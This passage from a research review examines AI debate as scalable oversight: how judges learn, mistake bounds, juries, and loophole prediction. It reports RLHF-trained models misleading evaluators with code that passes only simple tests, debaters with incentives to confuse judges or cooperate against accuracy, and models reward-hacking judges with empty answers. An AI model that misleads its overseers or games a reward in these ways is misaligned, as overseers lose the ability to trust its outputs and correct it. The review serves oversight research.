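The results for people don't hold for AI judges. Without any instructions about what to believe, Claude Sonnet 4 went from 85.3 per cent correct before the debates to 78.9 per cent afterwards, a fall that could be chance, while GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent. Carro and colleagues suggest that these models could already answer many of the questions, so a debate could do little to improve their accuracy.

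### Learning about a topic

Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate helped people answer a related question. In one of their examples, a participant might believe that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. The debate is about American policy in the 1970s. One side says the government banned supersonic passenger flights, restricting an existing market, and the other says it only funded exploratory research. Afterwards, the participant has to decide whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight.

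Of the 89 people who took this version, 50.6 per cent answered the question before the debate correctly, and 58.4 per cent answered a different question correctly after it. The later figure was not significantly better than guessing (95 per cent confidence interval 49 to 67 per cent). The two questions may also differ in difficulty, so the eight-point difference is not a reliable measure of improvement.

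Even a large and certain gain would not have shown that people had become better judges. Carro and colleagues wrote the questions so that the true answers within a topic all fit the same general belief. Someone who learns from the debate that Concorde carried passengers can work out that the accident probably involved a commercial flight, without getting better at spotting bad arguments. The results fit this explanation. Accuracy rose from 31.3 to 47.9 per cent among people who started with the wrong general belief, and fell slightly, from 73.2 to 70.7 per cent, among everyone else.

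A test of judging skill would need the second question to have its own debate on an unrelated topic, such as photographing black holes. Knowing about Concorde wouldn't help a judge there, but a habit of checking whether each side had answered the other's main point might.

### Seven months of debates

Michael and colleagues came closer to studying practice. Between February and August 2023, 19 people served as debaters and judges in 413 debates and consultancies, and learned the correct answer after each one. When the debaters were human, judges were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate and 74 per cent after a consultancy. These figures combine early and late sessions, and Michael and colleagues do not report whether anyone's accuracy rose with experience.

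With only 154 debates between people, or about eight per participant, it would be hard to tell whether judges improve with practice. Splitting the debates into an earlier and a later half would leave 77 in each, and an improvement of less than about 12 percentage points could easily be chance.

The group of participants also changed, and some were much better judges than others. The best two were right in all 36 human debates they judged between them, and everyone in the top half was right at least 90 per cent of the time. If a few weak judges had left in the spring, average accuracy would have risen in the summer without anyone learning. Researchers can also get better judges by choosing them carefully. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) selected 21 human judges for how well they agreed with others and explained their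 verdicts. They then compared the judges with each other, which shows differences in skill but not whether practice caused them.

Feedback ought to improve a judge's calibration, or how well their confidence matches their accuracy. Yet when Michael and colleagues' judges were at least 95 per cent sure of an answer in a human debate, they were right only 88 per cent of the time. This doesn't rule out improvement, since the early debates might account for most of the overconfidence. But experience corrects this kind of error slowly. In 20 debates, a judge who is right 95 per cent of the time makes one mistake on average, and one who is right 88 per cent of the time makes two or three, a difference few people would notice.

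Practice could fix some errors more easily than others. In a third of the debates that judges got wrong, they had stopped after one round or immediately after changing their minds, so nobody could challenge their reasoning. An experienced judge might learn to wait, though Michael and colleagues point out that a rule requiring another round would work too. In 46 per cent of the mistakes, including some where the judge also stopped too soon, the honest debater had not used the evidence well. A judge who can't read the story can only partly make up for that.

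### What the judges and the liars learned

Participants also met regularly to discuss sessions that had gone wrong. They already had plenty of experience with human debates, so they talked mostly about consultancies and AI debaters. They advised judges to ask for the text around particular quotations, and to describe a version of the story in which the other answer was right, so that the consultant would have to look for evidence against that version.

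The same people played the dishonest consultants, and the meetings produced advice for that role too. A consultant asked for evidence on the other side could reply that the story contained none, or appear cooperative if the judge was getting suspicious. Dishonest human consultants deceived judges 40 per cent of the time. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy only in June, when many of the judges had months of experience, so practice at judging debates didn't make people hard to fool. But the consultants had been practising as well, and the results can't separate the effect of their practice from the effect of the judges' practice.

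Some of what judges learned probably applied only to GPT-4, the AI debater, which was bad at defending wrong answers. Judges found that it might reveal the right answer if they asked for a summary of the whole story, and that an argument with few quotations was often dishonest. They were right 87 per cent of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for a wrong answer. The clue about quotations would be much less useful against people. Human consultants quoted an average of 402 characters of new text per round, compared with 169 for GPT-4, and still misled judges far more often. A judge who had practised only on GPT-4 might therefore trust a dishonest argument because it contained many quotations.

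Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, also used the same judges repeatedly. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, who completed an average of 8.8 debates and 6.6 consultancies on factual claims about the disease. Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent after debates and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent after consultancies. These averages again combine all sessions, but the researchers recorded an answer before each debate as well as after it, so their data could show whether debates helped people more as they gained experience. Carro and colleagues gave each participant only one debate so that earlier debates would not affect later answers, which is the effect a study of practice would have to measure.

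### Experienced evaluators and a model trained on approval

General experience may offer little protection when the model has learned what people look for. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to check a model's answers from before and after it was trained to win human approval. They hired 35 experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, who had three minutes to check each answer about a long passage. Ten students who knew Python well had ten minutes to check each program and could run their own tests. The study did not include debate or an opposing critic.

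Training the AI hardly improved its answers, but people approved more of them. For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on ratings of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot responses. The table shows how often people's verdicts were wrong and how often they accepted a wrong answer.

| Task | Wrong verdicts, before and after training | Wrong answers accepted, before and after training |
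|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first of these comparisons, readers ended up doing worse than chance. Between 71 and 90 per cent of evaluators made more mistakes with the trained model, so a few gullible people can't explain the results. Carelessness can't explain them either, because the readers used their full three minutes with both models and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained one.

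The programming results show how a sensible way of checking programs can become unreliable. In a pilot study, people usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two simplest tests available, even if it failed harder ones. Before training, wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but after training, some passed all three to five of the evaluator's tests. The trained model also made fewer of the obvious errors that programmers look for first, and its code was harder to read, so people had to rely even more on their tests.

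Wen and colleagues compared two versions of a model, so their figures don't show whether evaluators would have changed their habits after learning about their mistakes. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports major bugs in Wen and colleagues' code that made the model's training unrealistic and especially easy to exploit. After fixing the bugs in one experiment, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found no evidence for the original claims. They still accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. If they are right about the bugs, the error rates still describe how experienced people judged these particular answers, but they are poor evidence of what ordinary training does.

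### How to measure practice

None of these experiments measures how the same judges change over many debates while the dishonest side adapts to them. Kirchner and colleagues' pilot did follow the same ten people for a month, but the wrong solutions grew subtler during that time, which would hide any benefit from practice.

A better experiment would give every judge the correct answer after each practice debate. Some judges would face dishonest debaters who kept using the same tricks, and others would face dishonest debaters who looked for a new trick whenever the old one began to fail. All the judges would then judge debates on unfamiliar topics, with tricks they had never seen. Newcomers would judge the same debates to show how hard they were without practice.

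This would measure how fast judges learn and how much of their learning carries over to unfamiliar tricks. If a trick worked half as often after ten debates, and judges learned as Carlin and Manso's solitary investors do, the learning speed λ would be about 0.07 per debate. Suppose practice also cut the success rate of a familiar trick from 40 to 10 per cent. If an unfamiliar trick fooled 40 per cent of newcomers and 30 per cent of practised judges, a third of the improvement would have carried over. If it instead fooled 50 per cent of practised judges, practice would have made them easier to deceive.

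The experiment would have to be larger than previous ones. Detecting a rise in accuracy from 75 to 85 per cent would take roughly 250 verdicts from newcomers and 250 from practised judges, and more if some judges were consistently more accurate than others. Credit-card customers who had been charged a late fee got better at avoiding another, but lost most of that improvement within a year, so the experiment should also retest some judges after several months without practice.

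The final debates would need to include honest arguments that resembled the tricks. For example, if long arguments had usually been dishonest in the practice debates, the honest debater should sometimes need a long one in the final debates. Otherwise, a judge who had only learned to distrust long arguments would score as well as one who could find the flaws in them.

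## What decides whether the judge can stay ahead?

Learning theory limits how often anyone can fool a judge who finds out the right answer after every verdict. The limit holds even if the opponent knows exactly how the judge decides and chooses each argument to exploit that. It depends on two assumptions that can both fail in debate training.

### At most ten mistakes

Suppose there are ten possible warning signs of a dishonest argument, such as a quotation cut short or a term that changes its meaning. Some indicate dishonesty and the others are harmless. A judging rule is a list of signs, and a judge who follows it rejects any argument that has at least one of them. Each sign is either on the list or not, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible rules. One of these rules is always correct, but the judge doesn't know which.

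The judge can proceed like this:

1. Apply all the remaining rules to the argument and follow the majority.
2. Find out the right answer.
3. Discard every rule that gave the wrong answer.

Whenever the judge makes a mistake, at least half of the remaining rules were wrong, and the judge discards them. After ten mistakes, only one of the 1,024 rules can be left. The judge never discards the correct rule, so it can't make an eleventh mistake. With *N* rules, the limit is log₂ *N* mistakes. Twenty signs would give about a million rules and a limit of only 20 mistakes.

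The ten mistakes could all come in the first ten debates or be spread over a million. A developer can therefore use the limit to estimate the total damage, but not how fast the judge will learn.

The procedure assumes that the judge learns the right answer after each round. A single wrong correction could make the judge discard the correct rule permanently. It also assumes that some rule in the set is always correct. A more forgiving version, called weighted majority, copes with occasional failures by halving a rule's weight each time it is wrong instead of discarding it. If the best rule makes *m* mistakes, the judge makes at most

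2.41 × (*m* + log₂ *N*)

The number of mistakes the judge can make is limited because each one removes at least a quarter of the total weight, while the best rule keeps (½)^*m* of its starting weight after *m* mistakes. If the best of 1,024 rules is wrong in 100 out of 1,000 debates, the judge could be wrong in as many as 265.

The judge must also be able to apply all the rules. With 100 warning signs, the judge would make at most 100 mistakes, but no computer could keep track of 2¹⁰⁰ rules.

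A fund company's reset breaks the second assumption for a rule like "buy fund B", but not for "compare the fees every January". If there were 20 resets and each made a different one of 1,024 rules correct, an investor who knew when to start learning again could make up to 210 mistakes.

### When an opponent can force endless mistakes

Having many possible rules does not always make the judge's task hard. Suppose every argument has exactly one of 1,024 signs, and only one of those signs indicates dishonesty. There are again 1,024 possible rules, but a judge who accepts every argument until one turns out to be dishonest makes only one mistake.

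A more precise measure is the Littlestone dimension, the largest number of mistakes that an opponent can force on even the best possible learner. The opponent waits for each of the judge's verdicts and may then declare it wrong, as long as at least one rule in the set fits all the answers so far, including the new one. The Littlestone dimension is ten in the example with ten warning signs and one in the example above.

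For some sets of rules, the dimension is infinite. Suppose each argument has a vagueness score between 0 and 1, and those above some cutoff are dishonest, where the cutoff could be any number in that range. The opponent starts with an argument that scores 0.5. If the judge accepts it, the opponent declares it dishonest, which puts the cutoff below 0.5, and moves on to 0.25. If the judge rejects it, the opponent declares it honest and moves on to 0.75. Either way, half of the range is left, and the opponent can keep halving it forever. The judge is wrong every time, even though the rule is very simple.

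If the arguments arrived at random, the judge would soon make mistakes only near the cutoff. The judge can keep making mistakes forever only if an opponent chooses the arguments and can divide the scale without limit. If the cutoff could be in only 1,024 places, the judge would again make at most ten mistakes.

Real arguments have a limited length, so there are only finitely many of them, but this helps the judge little if it can't apply what it learns about one argument to the others. In the extreme case of zero carry-over, any combination of verdicts could be correct. The Littlestone dimension then equals the number of different arguments, and the opponent can fool the judge once with each. Arguments with flaws that nobody can locate are a different problem, because no rule the judge can apply separates them from sound ones.

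A low limit on mistakes is useful only if the developer can tolerate that many. A limit of ten would not be reassuring where one mistake could be disastrous. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* proposes that a good training reward might be sufficient where a few mistakes are acceptable and the developer can keep training the system while using it. It treats AI systems doing alignment research inside a company as a low-stakes case like this, provided the company's security is good enough.

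### The market model and debate training compared

Learning theory assumes that the opponent forces a mistake whenever it can, but the company in Carlin and Manso's model does so only when that is profitable. The main parts of their model have rough equivalents in debate training.

| Market model | Debate training |
|---|---|
| Cost of a reset, *c* | Training effort to find a new trick |
| Extra profit from an uninformed investor, *b* − *a* | Extra reward for fooling the judge |
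| Learning speed, λ | How often the judge is updated and how much it learns each time |
| Share of experts, *x*₀ | The judge's robustness before training |
| Competing firms | An opposing debater |

A reset in the market has a fixed cost, while the amount of trial and error needed to find a new trick in debate training varies unpredictably. Experts also protect the market more reliably than a judge's initial robustness protects it. An expert always finds the best fund, whatever the company changes, while a judge that resists nine tricks out of ten may still fail every time against the tenth.

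The comparison is weakest for competition. In the market model, rival firms share the profit from confusion, so each has less reason to pay for a reset. But no firm gains by explaining the trick to all investors, because it would lose its share of that profit and earn nothing from informed investors.

An opposing debater gets more reward for exposing confusion. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the opposing debater, Bob, gains 0.5 in reward if he turns four of the judge's eight votes against a wrong answer. He would gain just as much by turning them against a correct answer, so the researchers had to limit the length of his critiques.

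This incentive depends on zero-sum rewards. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) points out that without them, debaters have a reason to cooperate at the expense of accuracy. Even with zero-sum rewards, a losing debater may complicate the debate on purpose. If it has a 20 per cent chance of winning a clear debate, it can raise that chance to 50 per cent by confusing the judge so badly that the verdict is a coin toss.

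The opponent also has to know something that the judge doesn't. *When does debate help a weak judge?* compared debate with consultancy on coding and logic problems, using five pairings of debater and judge. In three pairings, debate improved the verdicts by about 14 to 16 points on a score that counts right and wrong answers equally. It made almost no difference in the other two. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling whether an answer was correct, and when the judge treated criticism as a reason to check the answer rather than as expert testimony.

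Judges don't always check the debaters' arguments. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* examined 12 debates about logic puzzles in which its strongest judge had chosen the wrong side. The judge's own faulty logic caused 11 of those mistakes, often after the losing debater had identified the flaw in the other side's argument.

### How often to update the judge

The limit of ten mistakes assumes that the judge learns after every verdict, but training produces answers in batches. Suppose each training step has 256 answers and the developer corrects the judge after each step. If a step contains any mistakes, the correction removes at least half of the remaining rules, so at most ten steps can contain mistakes. But each of those steps could contain up to 256 mistakes, which raises the limit to 2,560. If the developer updates the judge only once every 100 steps, the limit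 rises to 256,000, and training may reinforce the behaviour behind each of those mistakes.

The smaller model reached a fooled fraction of 0.3 against each of Wang's seven frozen judges within 50 steps, so even updating the judge every 50 steps would have been too late.

*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* compares a frozen judge with one updated at every step. The judge has to identify a picture from 4 of its 36 squares. An adviser who can see the whole picture commits to an answer and chooses which squares to show. In the debate version, an opponent chooses some of the squares. A program searches for the adviser's and opponent's best moves against the current judge, so neither has to learn how to play.

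The frozen judge had learned from randomly chosen squares. As the adviser became better at choosing squares to persuade it, the adviser's answers became less accurate on all six sets of pictures, by between 3.1 and 22.8 per cent. When the adviser had an opponent, accuracy stayed roughly level. But when the judge learned the right answer after every step, debate was no better than a single adviser. On handwritten digits, when the updated judge could see the squares but not the adviser's answer, it was right 95.8 per cent of the time with a single adviser and at most 92.3 per cent with an opponent. Before these updates, it had been right 60.6 per cent of the time with random squares.

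In this task, constant retraining on ground truth made an opponent unnecessary. But a judge with limited capacity and only four squares can't catch every lie, so some false claims may still look better to it than the truth, however much it is retrained. When the judge could also see the adviser's answer, the best policy it found was mostly to believe that answer.

The experiment can't show whether frequent updates would produce a cycle of new tricks and new defences, because only the judge learned. In debate training the debaters would learn too, and updating the judge could lead them to return to a trick that the judge had forgotten how to handle.

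### Juries

Judges with different weaknesses might compensate for each other. Irving and colleagues suggested in their 2018 proposal that a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges could be better than a single judge. They were concerned about belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion fits what one already believes.

Whether voting helps depends on how accurate the jurors are and whether they make the same mistakes. The table gives the chance that a majority is right if the jurors make their mistakes independently.

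| Each juror's chance of being right | Three jurors | Seven jurors |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78% | 87% |
| 40% | 35% | 29% |

A jury does worse than a single judge on questions that most people get wrong. In a talk at Cambridge, *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026) argues that debaters can steer an argument towards such questions. He proposes juries as a partial remedy that works when jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated, but warns that voting can amplify a bias they share. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, his employer, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), also identifies systematic human error as a weak point of debate.

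Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) make the theoretical case for juries in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, and Carro and colleagues tested several versions. For human juries, they combined individual verdicts from their debate experiments into group votes. The majority was right 43.1 per cent of the time before the debate and 62.5 per cent afterwards. Weighting each vote by the person's confidence raised the final figure to 65.3 per cent. Most of the improvement came from the debate rather than the voting, because individuals in a similar pool of participants were right 61.3 per cent of the time after the debate. Discussing the debate with other people did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0 per cent before the discussion and 62.2 per cent after it.

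Carro and colleagues also set up juries of three or seven language models, telling about half of each jury to start with a false belief about the topic. When all the jurors were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, debate did not significantly improve the accuracy of their votes. When they had to agree on a verdict, their accuracy fell from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent as they discussed the debate. Jurors in the minority tended to give in, more often when they were right than when they were wrong.

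Discussion helped only when the jurors were different models with different personas, raising accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent in juries of seven. But the researchers changed the models and the personas together, so they can't tell which mattered, and they did not test voting with diverse juries. Their debaters also argued for fixed positions and did not look for arguments that would fool the whole jury, which is the worst case that Voudouris and his co-authors consider crucial.

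Other experiments suggest that independent language models are hard to find. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured how strongly errors were correlated in juries made up of one model. The correlation was between 0.94 and 0.97 for Qwen3 models on one benchmark and about 0.7 for MiniMax models. A standard formula for the number of independent judges that would be as informative as *n* correlated ones is

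*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

where *ρ* is the correlation. With a correlation of 0.95, seven judges are worth about 1.04 independent ones. Mixed juries also did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent.

*SLMJury* (2026) tested all ten three-model juries drawn from five strong judges. The best jury was right 89.61 per cent of the time, compared with 89.55 per cent for the best single model. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 cases in which a specialised judging model was confidently wrong. In 82 of them, the median verdict of three language models was the same wrong answer.

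Different voting rules can deal with some of these problems. *RoPoLL* shows that one corrupted judge can shift an ordinary average by any amount, and proposes a robust average that works with up to half the jury corrupted. This would help if a debater learned to fool one juror, but not if it found a weakness that most of them shared. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias* recommends a minority veto, which treats an answer as suspect if even a few judges flag it. The veto was much more robust than majority voting when judges approved almost everything.

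A veto also rejects more correct answers. If seven independent judges each wrongly flag 5 per cent of correct answers, and one flag is enough to reject an answer, the jury will reject 30 per cent of correct answers. In a debate, the critic could get a correct answer rejected by misleading only the most gullible juror.

### Finding loopholes before training

A developer could also look for a judge's weaknesses before a debater finds them. But the judge may have many, and finding a trick that fools it doesn't show that a model will ever try that trick.

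In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) predicted which trick a model would exploit first. They studied 14 kinds of empty answer, such as a lone opening brace, random characters or a bare claim to be correct. They trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on maths problems against frozen judges, with no critic. The judges could compare each answer with the correct one, yet some accepted a lone opening brace on more than half of the problems.

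Their prediction uses a quantity they call exposure, the number of times per training step that a trick should earn a reward:

exposure = answers per step × share of answers that use the trick × chance that the judge accepts it

With 256 answers per step, a trick that appears in 2 per cent of answers and fools the judge 60 per cent of the time has an exposure of about 3.1. A trick that appears in 0.5 per cent of answers and fools the judge 90 per cent of the time has an exposure of about 1.2, so the model should exploit the less reliable trick first.

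The untrained model used these tricks in only 19 of 174,760 answers. Lyu and colleagues therefore added them to a short preliminary stage of training, varying how often each one appeared. They measured exposure after this stage and then ran the main training. The model exploited a trick in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the first trick it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. The trick that the judge accepted most often came first in only 6 of those 12 runs.

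Exposure also helped predict when exploitation would begin. In the main runs, it began after the winning trick had earned between 234 and 804 rewards, and doubling the exposure roughly halved the number of steps before it began. No trick with an exposure below 1.92 took hold.

A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers poorly predicted whether the model would exploit it. One judge was 93.3 per cent accurate, and the model exploited it in one of three runs on hard problems. A second judge, which developers trained from the first, was 97.9 per cent accurate, but the model exploited it in all three.

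All the exploitation occurred on hard problems. The training algorithm compares eight answers to the same problem and reinforces those that score above average. A trick has little advantage on an easy problem, where many honest answers also earn a reward, but on a hard one it may be the only answer the judge accepts. Lyu and colleagues calculate that a successful trick therefore had about 2.6 times as much influence on hard problems. In terms of the market model, confusion adds the most profit where honest success is rare, and developers most need a judge on those same questions.

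To simulate fixing a loophole, Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one of the tricks. Exposure correctly predicted the first trick exploited in three of them. In two runs, the rule blocked the trick the model had exploited the first time, and the model began exploiting another only 10 and 20 steps later than it had begun exploiting the original. The new trick was probably unusually easy to find, because the preliminary training had already taught it to the model.

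Exposure also doesn't predict what happens after the first trick takes hold. In several runs, another trick later replaced it. The new trick had low initial exposure, but the judge accepted it more often. Once most answers use one trick, another can spread only if it works better.

A developer could use these predictions to schedule updates to the judge. In the main runs, successful tricks earned rewards 1.2 to 2.6 times as fast as their initial exposure implied. For a trick with an exposure of 5, exploitation might therefore begin between about step 18 and step 134. To be safe, the developer would update the judge before step 18, then measure exposure again because both the judge and the model would have changed. Lyu and colleagues did not test this, and their results come from one small model over 300 steps.

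The method also works only for tricks that someone has thought to look for. Lyu and colleagues' software ignored any answer that contained real mathematical work. Judges in Wang's experiments fell for ordinary mistakes but not for empty answers, and late in training one judge also accepted 97 per cent of the wrong answers that had been cut off.
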